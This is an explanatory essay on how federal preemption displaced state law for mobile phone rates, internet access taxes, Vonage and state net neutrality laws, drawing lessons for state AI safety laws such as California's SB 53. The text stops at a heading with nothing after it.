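# How Earlier Industries Used Federal Preemption Against State Regulation, and What It Predicts for State AI Safety Laws

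## What is federal preemption, and why do companies ask for it?

Federal preemption is the rule by which federal law displaces state law. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, whatever their state's constitution or statutes provide. Congress and the state legislatures can pass laws on many of the same subjects, so preemption affects many industries. It shapes the law on medicines, banking, air travel, securities, car safety and tobacco, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023).

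Companies care about preemption because it can free them from state rules they dislike. Telephone and internet companies, derivatives dealers, drug makers and online gambling companies have all tried to use it that way, with very different results. Since 2025, some members of Congress have tried to use it to free AI companies from state rules. Those companies now face state AI safety laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety information and protects employees who report dangers.

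### The three forms of preemption

A hypothetical law helps distinguish the forms of preemption. Suppose a state requires every company that develops large AI models to report any serious incident, such as the theft of a model or an injury that a model helped cause, to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If neither Congress nor a federal agency has made law on the subject, preemption will not normally apply, because there is no federal law to take priority under the Supremacy Clause.

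**Express preemption** occurs when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. For example, Congress could require AI developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 15 days and bar states from imposing reporting requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. That clause would override a state law requiring reports within 72 hours, even though a company could obey both laws by filing early. The Supreme Court settled that point in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), when it rejected California slaughterhouse rules that went beyond federal meat inspection law, although slaughterhouses could follow both. The state could still copy the 15-day deadline into its own law and let injured people sue over violations, because the Court has read similar clauses to allow state duties that match federal ones.

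How much state law a federal statute preempts depends on its wording. Congress has barred states from enforcing laws "related to" airline prices, routes and services, and in 1992 the Supreme Court read that phrase broadly enough to stop a state from policing how airlines advertised their fares. The railroad safety statute preempts less, because it lets states regulate a subject until there is a federal rule "covering" it. An airline-style clause about AI incidents would almost certainly preempt the 72-hour law. Under the railroad wording, a federal rule on stolen models alone would probably leave the state free to require reports of injuries.

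Under **field preemption**, courts infer that federal law displaces state law because it covers a whole subject and leaves states no room to regulate. If Congress created a licensing agency for AI developers, with its own inspectors, reporting schedule and penalties, and never mentioned state law, a court could conclude that Congress meant only the agency to regulate incident reporting. The 72-hour law would then be preempted even if the state rewrote it to match the federal rule word for word. Arizona lost such a case in 2012 over a statute that made it a state crime to break a federal rule on immigrants' registration papers.

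Courts are reluctant to find that federal law occupies a field. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has refused to infer this from the detail of a federal scheme alone, since Congress often writes detailed statutes without meaning to exclude the states. The Court has also kept some fields narrow. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet in 1983 the Court let California hold up new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because California's reasons were economic. A state defending the 72-hour law would similarly look for a purpose outside the federal field.

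**Conflict preemption** occurs when courts infer that federal law displaces a state law because a company cannot obey both, or because the state law obstructs the federal purpose. For example, if a federal statute forbade developers to tell anyone but the FBI about a stolen model for 30 days, they could not also meet the state's 72-hour reporting requirement, so the state law would give way. The Supreme Court has interpreted "impossible" much more broadly than this, applying it even where a company could have asked federal regulators for permission to comply with state law, or could have stopped selling the product.

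Obstruction gives judges more latitude. Congress might instead invite developers to report near misses to a federal office in confidence, hoping for candor, while a state requires them to report the same facts to a prosecutor within three days. A developer could obey both laws, but a court might find that the state law makes companies less candid with the federal office. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected this line of reasoning in 2009, arguing that it lets courts strike down state laws to serve policy goals that appear nowhere in the text of a federal statute.

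### How much state law survives

Congress also chooses whether a federal standard works as a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed. The Clean Water Act, for example, allows state pollution standards stricter than the federal standard (ChangeLab Solutions, 2009) but displaces weaker ones. If the federal 15-day deadline is a floor, it preempts a 30-day state deadline but not the 72-hour law. A ceiling is a federal standard that states may not exceed, so a 15-day ceiling would preempt the 72-hour law.

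Floors and ceilings can look like mirror images, but *Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee, 2007) argued that they affect institutions in fundamentally different ways. In the example, a state that thinks 15 days is too slow can require faster action under a floor. If Congress picks the wrong number for a ceiling, every state is stuck with it until Congress or an agency changes it.

Federal statutes often contain a savings clause, a provision listing the state powers that the statute leaves alone. A clause usually protects state law well if it provides that nothing in the statute preempts a named category of state law. Some clauses provide only that complying with federal standards does not excuse a company from liability under state law, and these protect less than they seem to. The federal car safety statute had a clause of the second kind when the Court decided *Geier v. American Honda* (2000),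 a suit over a car without a driver's airbag. The justices agreed that, because of the clause, the statute's express preemption provision did not bar the lawsuit. But the Court held that the lawsuit failed anyway because it conflicted with the purpose of the federal safety rules.

When a federal statute's text is unclear, a state can appeal to the presumption against preemption, the courts' starting assumption that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers. In its classic 1947 statement of the presumption, the Supreme Court protected those powers "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress." Protecting public safety is one of the most traditional state powers, so the presumption should help the 72-hour law, but the law's defenders could not count on it. The Court has decided several preemption cases without mentioning the presumption, and in 2016 it suggested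 that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly to apply that suggestion. Some lawyers would abandon the presumption entirely. Dinh (2007) argued in *Regulatory Preemption*, testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, that nothing in the Constitution supports it.

A moratorium bans states, usually for a fixed period, from passing or enforcing laws on a subject. Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may regulate private parties but may not order states how to legislate, so a valid ban has to give companies a right to be free of the state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, which the Senate then removed by 99 votes to 1. Bullock (2025) objected in *AI Federalism* that it would have displaced nearly all state law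 aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing."

Null preemption is the displacement of state rules without federal rules to replace them. The main case study in *Null Preemption* (Nash, 2010) is from the 2000s, when the Environmental Protection Agency refused to let states limit greenhouse gases from cars and also declined to set its own limits. Nash found only a narrow justification for such gaps, which had been rare, and thought they might become more common.

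Congress has sometimes left a regulatory gap on purpose. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 reduced federal control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating them, because Congress had decided that competition should set them. Bullock accepts this as sound policy. The act covered a narrow, well-understood subject and left in place state laws on airport zoning, pilot licensing and damaged luggage.

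### Why industries that oppose regulation ask for it

An AI developer that would oppose any federal reporting duty today may want one once twenty states have passed their own. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian described a similar change in industry's position in a 1985 study of how environmental law moved from the states to the federal government. They argued that the first significant federal air pollution laws came about partly because the car and soft-coal industries, facing inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, asked Congress for uniform standards that would override them. The carmakers got much of what they wanted. Since 1967, federal law has barred every state except California from setting its own emission standards for new cars.

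DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, called this behavior "defensive preemption" and looked for it in climate policy. Congress had passed no law limiting greenhouse gases, and states had begun to set quotas for renewable power, cap power plant emissions and limit car exhaust. Industry responded by seeking a single federal law that would displace the state ones. Environmental groups, unsatisfied with the state measures, also went to Congress. DeShazo and Freeman called the overlap between the two sides' interests "the regulatory sweet spot" and expected that federal climate legislation would soon include tradable emission permits.

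The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. State laws had led both sides to seek federal legislation, as the theory holds, but that was not enough to pass it. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* offers a different explanation, which also covers this failure. Heavily developed states that were already moving toward regulation supported federal air standards because the standards burdened their less developed rivals, while climate legislation failed because most states were sure to lose from it in the short and medium term. If that is right, a united industry still needs enough states whose senators see a gain in the bill.

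Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, uses the same pattern to argue that courts should presume that state law survives. Members of Congress represent a large and varied country, and they tend to leave divisive questions to agencies and concentrate on services to constituents. A state legislature can get such a question onto Congress's agenda by regulating a business, because the business then goes to Congress for relief. Business groups have a steady incentive to raise these questions in Congress. People who oppose preemption organize less consistently and rely more on publicity than on congressional procedure. Under the presumption Hills wants, companies must ask Congress openly for what they want, and the public can watch the argument, whereas companies have less need to ask if courts find preemption easily.

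Unlike most defenses of state power, Hills's argument doesn't require the state law to be good, but it does assume that Congress can act when asked. When Congress is deadlocked, even a bad state law stays in force. Companies can also go around Congress, since federal agencies can sometimes displace state law by regulation.

### The case for one national rule

Suppose all fifty states adopt incident-reporting laws. One requires a report within 24 hours and another within 72. One counts an attempted theft as an incident, and another starts counting the time when an engineer first suspects a problem. A developer that sells its model in every state must check a single event against fifty laws when its staff should be containing the damage. A large company can pay lawyers to do this, but a start-up faces much the same bill with a fraction of the revenue.

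*Preserving The Vital Role Of Preemption In Our Constitutional Scheme* (Untereiner, 2007) presented the business case for preemption to the Senate on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. In a later article quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Untereiner argued that without preemption a national business will face "complicated, overlapping, and sometimes even conflicting legal regimes." Untereiner also argued that federal regulators are better placed to write rules for complex products because they have technical expertise and a national view that city officials, elected judges and juries lack.

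One large state can also end up setting policy for the whole country. A restaurant chain can follow different rules in different states, but an AI company would struggle to train and maintain fifty versions of a model. If one state is too big a market to leave, the company may follow that state's rule everywhere. Residents of the other forty-nine states then live under a law made by legislators they cannot vote out. In an essay for the University of Chicago's law review, Decker found a related "fear of proliferation" running through preemption decisions, in which courts fear that if one state or city law survives, others will copy it.

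Harms that cross state borders are another reason for national law. A state with a polluting factory keeps the jobs while the smoke blows into neighboring states, and states that compete for factories have a reason to weaken their standards. An AI model developed in one state could likewise injure people in all the others. But this argument supports a federal floor, because the problem is that some states regulate too little. To justify a ceiling, a company has to show that a strict state's rule burdens outsiders more than its benefits justify.

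### The case for leaving states free to act

Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known defense of letting states regulate differently in a 1932 dissent. He wrote that a willing state may "serve as a laboratory" for untried policies without endangering the others (quoted in Glicksman 2006). Nobody yet knows, for example, whether 72 hours is a sensible deadline for reporting an AI incident. If several states choose different deadlines, regulators can compare how many reports arrive and how many are useful. A federal ceiling imposed early would end that comparison before it produced results.

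The history of earlier technologies lends this argument some support. Cities regulated electric power at first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935 Congress took charge of interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Bullock finds that federal and state roles were also worked out gradually in aviation, railroads, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet. Bullock concedes that the most advanced AI development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, that federal regulation would ideally be better, and that premature state rules can lock in bad choices. But Bullock objects to preemption that comes before Congress has decided on a federal policy and that reaches further than the policy does.

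State law can also provide an injured person's only remedy. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a nuclear laboratory argued that federal control of nuclear safety shielded it from punitive damages over a worker's plutonium contamination. The Supreme Court upheld the award. Congress had provided no federal remedy for people hurt in nuclear accidents, and the justices found it "difficult to believe" that Congress would have taken away their state remedies without saying so.

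The same worry applies to laws that prevent harm. If Congress displaced the 72-hour law and no federal office collected reports, regulators might not hear of an incident until someone was hurt. *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, in the journal *Democracy*, goes further and treats the spillover of one state's law onto others as a useful substitute for action by a Congress that prefers to avoid hard decisions. These arguments are strong against null preemption but much weaker against a federal law with real duties and an agency that enforces them.

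Four questions help show what companies get when they ask for preemption: who asked, what state law was at stake, what replaced it, and whether the result lasted. The same questions apply to telephone and internet companies, derivatives dealers, drug makers and gambling companies. Carmakers, for example, asked for preemption. States other than California lost the power to write their own emission standards for new cars, and federal standards replaced theirs. The ban on state standards is still in the Clean Air Act nearly sixty years later, although successive administrations have fought over how much freedom California's exception allows.

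## How did mobile phone and internet companies get free of state rules?

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate calls that crossed state lines. Section 152(b) of the act denied the FCC jurisdiction over "intrastate communication service," so state utility commissions set local rates. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC wanted phone companies to write off their equipment faster, which would have raised local rates, and the Court held that the FCC could not make states use its method when setting those rates.

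A company that disliked state rules on local service could ask Congress to change this division, or try to persuade the FCC that its in-state service was inseparable from the rest. Mobile phone companies won a new law from Congress in 1993. Vonage, which sells phone service over the internet, went to the FCC in 2003.

### Mobile phones and the 1993 budget law

Commercial cellular service began in 1983, and the FCC licensed only two companies in each market. Their revenue grew from $482 million in 1986 to over $6.7 billion in 1991, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. GAO also noted that critics complained the two-company market kept prices high.

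By January 1993, 22 states and Puerto Rico regulated cellular rates in some way, according to a trade association list in Hazlett (2003), *Is Federal Preemption Efficient in Cellular Phone Regulation*. Many did little. New York, for example, made companies file their prices but hardly reviewed them. Some states controlled the wholesale price that the two licensed carriers charged resellers, independent companies that bought network capacity in bulk and sold it to the public.

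California's utility commission adopted a new way of setting cellular rates that would have cut them by 30 percent or more. In May 1993, under pressure from the cellular operators, it agreed to reconsider, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column. This disappointed the resellers, who had asked for the new method.

Three months later, Congress amended the Communications Act to bar state and local governments from regulating mobile companies' rates or their entry into the market. The amendment, section 332(c)(3), set aside section 152(b) for mobile service, but a savings clause let states regulate the "other terms and conditions" of service. Congress passed the amendment as part of that year's budget law. Ellen LeVine, a lawyer for the California commission, described it to RCR Wireless as a last-minute addition in *CPUC's Move to Allow Bundling Helps State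 in Regulation Battle*.

Congress wanted one set of rules because the FCC had been regulating some mobile companies heavily and others hardly at all, although they were starting to compete for the same customers. The same budget law let the FCC auction radio licenses, and the FCC used the auctions to bring in new competitors.

States could still ask the FCC for permission to regulate rates. A state that was already regulating them on June 1, 1993 could keep its rules in force while the FCC considered its petition. To get permission, a state had to prove that market conditions failed to protect subscribers from unreasonable or discriminatory rates. The FCC listed eight kinds of evidence it would consider, such as each company's rate of return and the barriers facing new competitors, and warned states that they would have to "clear substantial hurdles."

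Eight states petitioned the FCC to keep regulating cellular rates. Wyoming withdrew after its legislature passed a deregulation bill, and in May 1995 the FCC rejected the other seven petitions, from Arizona, California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Louisiana, New York and Ohio. *FCC Rules Local Public Utilities Can't Regulate Wireless Charges* (Gregson, 1995) reports that the cellular trade association had lobbied hard for that result. Some of the states had asked for very little. RCR Wireless' *Carriers Oppose State Oversight of California's Cellular Industry* reports that California wanted to keep control for about 18 months while it finished a study of rates.

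Connecticut went to court to challenge the FCC's rejection of its request to keep regulating wholesale rates. The state had regulated them since 1986 and wanted to continue until 1996, or 1997 at the latest. Its regulators had found a highly concentrated market in which the licensees' own retail arms sold service to the public for less than independent resellers paid for it wholesale. But they called their evidence on the companies' profits and pricing "inconclusive," and they never found that the rates themselves were unreasonable. The FCC replied that a lack of full competition was not enough. When Congress banned state rate regulation, it knew that each market had only two companies, so an exception for such markets would have defeated the purpose of the ban.

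The Second Circuit upheld the FCC in *Connecticut Department of Public Utility Control v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996). Judges defer heavily to the FCC in such cases, and the missing finding alone was enough to defeat the state. Connecticut also argued that the FCC had judged the market by competition that had not yet arrived, but the court answered that cellular companies were already cutting prices to prepare for it. The big carriers backed the FCC, while two resellers sided with the state, whose rules controlled the wholesale prices they paid.

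### What happened to prices

The states had warned that prices would be higher without their regulation. Hazlett compared that prediction with national figures. The average price per minute rose from 51 cents in 1991 to 57 cents in 1993, then fell back to 51 cents by 1995, the year after most states stopped regulating rates. By 2002 it was about 12 cents. Hazlett, a former FCC chief economist, wrote the article while California was considering new consumer rules for mobile companies. He disclosed a role at a firm that had consulted for Verizon Wireless.

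Studies of the years before preemption also found little benefit from state regulation. One by the economist William Shew, which Hazlett summarizes, compared 95 markets in 1985, 1988 and 1991. Prices were usually higher in the regulated markets, but the difference was not statistically significant in two of the three comparisons. Duso (2001) found that regulation did not significantly reduce prices where states used it. But it also found that regulation would have worked better in the unregulated markets, because companies had lobbied successfully against it where it threatened them most. If that is right, results from the regulated markets are a poor guide to what regulation could have done elsewhere.

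*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), by the MIT economist Jerry Hausman, used data on mobile phone subscriptions in the 30 largest markets from 1989 to 1993. At a given price, and after allowing for income, population and commuting time, regulated markets had roughly 14 to 15 percent fewer subscribers. This estimate measures demand rather than price, and it does not show why fewer people subscribed. Prices varied widely even under a single regulator. The highest monthly price in the sample was $125, in New York City, and the lowest was $55, in Buffalo, in the same state.

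New competition could also explain the falling prices. The FCC began auctioning licenses for personal communications services (PCS), a newer kind of mobile network, in late 1994, and the first PCS networks opened about a year later. The FCC's first annual report on mobile competition, from 1995, suggested that the expected arrival of these networks was already lowering prices. Hazlett accepts that this may explain the early price cuts, but points out that when the states asked to keep control, they knew the new companies were coming.

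Hazlett's own subscriber figures for the ten largest markets favor the competition story. They show the share of residents with a mobile phone:

| | March 1990 | September 1996 | December 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four markets in states that had regulated rates | 2.0% | 9.6% | 47.0% |
| Six markets in other states | 3.0% | 19.3% | 49.5% |

The four markets were further behind in subscribers in 1996, two years after state regulation ended, than in 1990. They caught up only in the years when new competitors were building networks across the country. If regulation had been the main thing keeping subscriber numbers down, the four markets should have started catching up soon after it ended. These markets may also have lagged because some of their cellular companies opened later, and Hazlett does not know whether regulation caused that delay.

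There is fairly good evidence that state rate rules did little for customers. The evidence that preemption itself lowered prices is much weaker, because the law that ended state regulation also helped new competitors enter the market. Federal control had costs too. Hausman estimated that FCC indecision delayed cellular service by seven to ten years and cost consumers at least $16.7 billion, in 1994 dollars, in 1983 alone.

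### The powers that states kept

The savings clause left room for argument about which rules counted as rate regulation. Davis, Kruse and Pollard (1994), writing for state regulators, suggested that commissions could use their power over "other terms and conditions" to watch for barriers to competition, as long as the requirements were not onerous. The California Public Utilities Commission went further in its *Order Denying Application for Rehearing* (1998), defending its authority to make carriers open parts of their networks to resellers over the objections of AirTouch, AT&T, GTE and Sprint.

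States won some of these fights. In 1997 the FCC ruled that Texas could make mobile companies pay into state funds that subsidize phone service. In 2005 the FCC tried to stop states from regulating the separate charges, or line items, on mobile bills, arguing that rules about them were rules about rates. State advocates replied that billing was one of the "other terms and conditions," and in 2006 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the states.

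The federal ban on state regulation of rates and entry has lasted more than thirty years, partly because it clearly covered just those two subjects. The FCC replaced state price controls with a policy of licensing more competitors.

### A temporary ban on internet taxes

Internet companies asked for relief from taxes. In the 1990s some states began to tax the monthly fee for internet access, and online businesses feared that thousands of state and local governments would each impose their own tax. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which President Clinton signed in October 1998, barred new taxes on internet access for three years. It also banned multiple taxes, such as when two states tax the same online purchase without giving credit for each other's tax, and discriminatory taxes, such as when a state taxes a magazine sold online but not the same magazine sold in a shop. The act did not exempt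 online shopping from ordinary sales tax, although people often thought it did. That tax was already hard to collect from out-of-state sellers because of a 1992 Supreme Court decision.

The act let a state keep taxing internet access if it had imposed and enforced the tax before October 1998. States that already relied on this revenue therefore had less reason to fight the bill. The act also set up a commission to recommend a lasting policy. Its members could not reach the two-thirds majority required for formal recommendations, and Congress extended the ban instead.

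| Law signed | Ban ran until | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | October 2001 | Three-year ban, with an exemption for existing access taxes |
| November 2001 | November 2003 | Renewed the ban after a lapse of about five weeks |
| December 2004 | November 2007 | Renewed the ban after a lapse of 13 months and extended it to broadband over phone lines |
| October 2007 | November 2014 | Seven-year extension with a revised definition of internet access |
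| September 2014 to December 2015 | October 2016 | Several short extensions, attached to spending bills |
| February 2016 | No end date | Permanent ban; existing access taxes had to end by July 2020 |

Congress kept the ban on state taxes on internet access and expanded it in 2004. Phone companies had complained that some states taxed their broadband lines as telecommunications while cable companies' internet service went untaxed. Congress responded by applying the ban to both, which put more revenue out of the states' reach.

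By 2016 seven states still taxed internet access under the exemption: Hawaii, New Mexico, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed the ban, estimated that these states would lose close to $1 billion a year when the exemption ended. It also estimated that states and localities would give up about $6.5 billion a year in potential revenue. The second estimate is less firm because it assumes that states with a sales tax would have applied it to internet access, which most had not done before 1998.

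The moratorium was a case of null preemption, since Congress put no federal tax in place of the state ones. Its supporters had presented it as a pause for study, but each time it was due to expire, Congress had to decide whether to let states tax people's internet bills, and few members wanted to be blamed for allowing it. The states did lose revenue, but the losses were spread over many budgets, and most states had never collected the money.

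### Vonage and calls over the internet

Vonage customers make calls by plugging an ordinary phone into an adapter connected to broadband. A customer living in Florida can choose a Minneapolis number, and can take the adapter to a hotel in Ohio and make calls from there. In 2003 Minnesota's utility commission ruled that this was telephone service, so Vonage would have to obtain state certification, file its prices with the state and arrange for emergency calls. Vonage persuaded a federal judge to block the order and also petitioned the FCC.

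Congress had not passed a law for internet calls like the 1993 mobile phone law, so section 152(b) still protected the states' power over calls within their borders. The FCC relied on an exception that the Supreme Court had recognized in the *Louisiana* case, which lets the FCC displace state regulation of in-state service if that service can't be separated from interstate service and the state's rules would frustrate a valid federal policy.

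In November 2004 the FCC ruled that Vonage met both conditions. A phone number no longer showed where a caller was, and Vonage had no business reason to find out. The FCC refused to make the company build a tracking system just so Minnesota could regulate in-state calls. Any Minnesota rule would therefore also apply to calls between other states.

The FCC then had to identify the federal policy at stake. It had not decided whether Vonage sold an "information service," which it left largely unregulated, or a "telecommunications service," which it regulated more closely. It concluded that the classification did not matter, because it no longer required certification or price lists from new competitors offering either kind of service. The argument that a federal choice not to regulate can displace state law was less successful in the later fight over net neutrality.

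The order left in place general state laws against fraud and deceptive advertising. In February 2005 intruders shot a couple in their Houston home, and their daughter could not reach 911 on the family's Vonage phone. Texas sued Vonage under such a law the next month, alleging that it had misled customers about its emergency service. In May the FCC ordered internet phone companies to connect emergency calls to local dispatchers by late November. The FCC had blocked Minnesota's emergency requirement a year before the federal one took effect.

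Minnesota and other states challenged the Vonage order, and in 2007 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it. The court accepted that the FCC could weigh the cost and difficulty of separating calls by state, even if it might be possible. It did not decide whether the order also protected phone service that cable companies sell to a fixed address, where the caller's location is known, because the FCC had only predicted that it would override state rules there.

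Vonage's victory depended on its inability to track whether its customers' calls crossed state lines. In 2006 the FCC said that a company able to do so would lose the order's protection. In 2010 it went further and let states require companies like Vonage to pay into state phone subsidy funds, as long as the charges did not conflict with federal rules.

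## Why could the federal communications regulator not block state net neutrality laws?

The Eighth Circuit upheld the Vonage order without deciding whether Congress had given the FCC the power to displace state law on internet calls. About ten years later, the FCC tried to override state net neutrality laws. This time, the states and consumer groups that sued challenged its power to do so, and the FCC lost.

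They relied on *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, the 1986 case about how phone companies write off their equipment. The FCC had at first told states they could keep their own write-off methods when setting local rates. In 1983 it reversed itself and argued that it could override state rules that frustrated federal policy, in this case competition in the phone industry. The phone companies warned that slow write-offs had left a shortfall of as much as $26 billion on local companies' books.

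Without judging the policy, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power, so it can displace state law only within that power. Section 152(b) denied the FCC power over in-state service, and the FCC could not overcome that limit by arguing that its own approach would work better.

A footnote in the opinion became the basis of the impossibility exception, which covers services whose interstate and intrastate parts cannot be separated. The FCC later used this exception for Vonage. Phone equipment did not qualify because accountants could divide its cost between local and long-distance use, and each regulator could then apply its own depreciation rules to its share.

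### The two legal classes of internet service

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike. Rules that enforce it usually stop providers from blocking websites or apps, slowing them down (known as throttling), or giving some priority for payment. Supporters worry that a company controlling the line into a customer's home will use it against rivals. In 2005, for example, the FCC fined Madison River, a phone company that had blocked Vonage calls. Opponents argue that the rules raise costs and discourage investment.

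The FCC's power to write net neutrality rules depends on how the law classifies broadband. Under the Communications Act, as Congress amended it in 1996, a "telecommunications service" carries information, unchanged, between points the user chooses. An "information service" offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information over telecommunications. Title II of the act treats sellers of telecommunications services as common carriers, like traditional phone companies, and gives the FCC broad power over their prices and practices. Under Title I, which covers information services, the FCC can regulate only in support of a duty that another part of the act imposes on it.

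Broadband has features of both. It carries data between customers and websites, but providers also supply functions such as the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. In *Brand X* (2005) the Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous and let the FCC choose. The classification has changed repeatedly since then:

| Date | Who acted | Class of service | Federal net neutrality rules |
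|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | FCC | Information | Adopted; the D.C. Circuit struck down most of them in 2014 |
| 2015 | FCC | Telecommunications | Adopted; the D.C. Circuit upheld them in 2016 |
| December 2017 | FCC | Information | Repealed, with effect from 2018 |
| April 2024 | FCC | Telecommunications | Adopted again, but a court blocked them before they took effect |
| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Information | Struck down |

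### The 2018 order

The FCC adopted *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018) in December 2017. The order first returned broadband to its earlier classification as an information service. The FCC reasoned that customers buy broadband to acquire, store and use information, and that functions such as the domain name system are inseparable from the connection. The order then repealed the bans on blocking, throttling and paid priority because the FCC judged that their costs outweighed their benefits. Providers still had to disclose such practices to the public.

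The FCC also concluded that it had no statutory authority to impose net neutrality rules once broadband was an information service. That conclusion supported the repeal but weakened the last step, in which the FCC declared state laws preempted. The declaration covered any state or local measure that would impose requirements the FCC had "repealed or decided to refrain from imposing," or stricter requirements on any aspect of broadband that the order addressed. The FCC wanted one national policy instead of a patchwork.

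The FCC gave two legal grounds for overriding state law. One was the impossibility exception, since a single internet connection carries both in-state and interstate traffic. The other was a federal policy of leaving information services unregulated, which the FCC based partly on a 1996 statute that describes an internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation."

### Why the D.C. Circuit rejected the preemption

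Mozilla, consumer groups and a coalition of states challenged the order. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification because *Brand X* had left that choice to the FCC. Judge Patricia Millett agreed reluctantly, calling the result "unhinged from the realities of modern broadband service." But the court voted two to one to strike down the order's preemption of state laws.

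The majority looked for a source of power and found none. The FCC had express authority over phone service, radio and cable television, and it had just taken broadband out of the part of the act that covers phone service. Its supporting authority under Title I was no help either, since it had to serve a duty in one of those other parts. The majority then rejected the FCC's two grounds:

- The impossibility exception helps to decide whether a service falls on the state or the federal side of section 152(b). It does not give the FCC power to regulate a service that Congress never put under its control.
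- The 1996 language about an unfettered internet is a statement of policy, and policy statements delegate no authority. The FCC had itself called the passage "hortatory" elsewhere in the same order.

The court still allowed companies to argue that a particular state law conflicted with what remained of the 2018 order, and judges could examine the facts of each case. The FCC could not use that argument to save its blanket ban, because its lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the ban went further than ordinary conflict preemption. Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who had voted against the order, welcomed the end of an "unlawful effort to block states and localities," according to *Administrative Law Recent Case* in the *Harvard Law Review*.

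### The dissent

Judge Stephen Williams thought the majority had given the FCC a victory with no practical effect. The FCC had found that providers could not apply different rules to in-state and interstate traffic, and the challengers did not contest this in court. A provider that had to follow California's rules for some of its traffic would therefore have to follow them for all of it. Williams predicted that "the most draconian state policy" would prevail.

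Williams argued that because Congress had let the FCC choose between heavy and light regulation, it must have meant a choice of light regulation to count nationally. Under Title II, the FCC can decide not to apply a provision to a service (known as forbearance), and section 160(e) then bars states from applying that provision too. On the majority's view, the FCC could impose partial deregulation nationally but would lose control to the states as soon as it deregulated fully. Williams also pointed out that the FCC had not given up its power for good, since it could move broadband back to Title II.

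The majority replied that the FCC could have kept broadband under Title II and used forbearance to regulate it lightly, but could not leave Title II and keep the preemption power that came with it. Williams answered that no agency could sensibly find that a market needed utility-style regulation and, in the same order, waive nearly all of it.

That exchange is central to the case. Williams was right that the majority's reading produces an odd result, and it is hard to believe that Congress planned it. But the 1996 act expressly requires states to follow federal forbearance and has no equivalent rule for information services. Under Section 152(b), states also control in-state service by default. A court following *Louisiana* therefore has good reason to leave the gap for Congress to fill.

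### California's law

In September 2018, before the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Mozilla*, California enacted SB 822, which wrote the FCC's 2015 rules into state law for broadband customers in California. It also restricted zero-rating, in which a provider exempts certain apps or websites from a customer's data limit. The Justice Department and four industry trade groups sued. California agreed not to enforce the law while *Mozilla* was pending, and the Justice Department dropped its suit in 2021 after President Biden took office.

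The trade groups accepted that the FCC no longer had the power to adopt net neutrality rules, but still argued that California's law conflicted with the FCC's reasons for giving up that power. In the Ninth Circuit's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), three judges unanimously refused to block the law. They held that an agency's policy preferences cannot displace state law unless the agency has authority to regulate. The groups also argued that the federal disclosure rule barred stricter state rules, but the judges found nothing in *Mozilla* to support that.

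The decision came early in the lawsuit, and Judge Clifford Wallace warned in a separate opinion against treating such early rulings as final. The trade groups dropped the case a few months later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the decision also bound federal courts in Washington and Oregon, which had passed their own net neutrality laws.

Some evidence supports Williams's prediction that one state's rules would spread. In March 2021, as California began to enforce SB 822, AT&T stopped exempting sponsored content from data limits nationwide and blamed the California law. AT&T opposed the law and so had an incentive to exaggerate its reach, but it did withdraw the offer in other states.

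### New York's price cap

New York's law went further by controlling prices. The Affordable Broadband Act of 2021 required providers to offer low-income households a basic plan with download speeds of either 25 megabits per second for $15 a month or 200 megabits per second for $20, according to Fierce Network's *Court upholds low-cost internet law in blow to ISPs*. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect.

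The Second Circuit reversed that decision in April 2024 by two votes to one. The industry had argued that federal law occupied the whole field of interstate communications rates, but the court found that the Communications Act does not regulate rates comprehensively enough to imply that Congress meant to exclude the states, as Light Reading's *ISP groups renew ACP push as New York mandates $15 broadband* reports. The companies also argued that the cap conflicted with the 2018 order, which failed for much the same reason as in California. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), Judge Alison Nathan wrote that an agency cannot exclude states from an area where it "lacks regulatory authority". Judge Richard Sullivan would have dismissed the appeal on procedural grounds.

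Nathan suggested that the companies could instead lobby New York's legislature, ask Congress to expand the FCC's authority over information services, or ask the FCC to reclassify broadband, which the FCC had voted to do the day before.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal, and New York's Affordable Broadband Act took effect on January 15, 2025. Community Networks' *Supreme Court Still Won't Review N.Y. Affordable Broadband Act* reports that the state tentatively exempted providers with fewer than 20,000 subscribers, while the larger companies that must comply reach 95 percent of the state's homes and businesses. The industry had told the justices that other states would copy New York. AT&T responded to the law by withdrawing its wireless home internet service from the state.

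### The end of the federal rules

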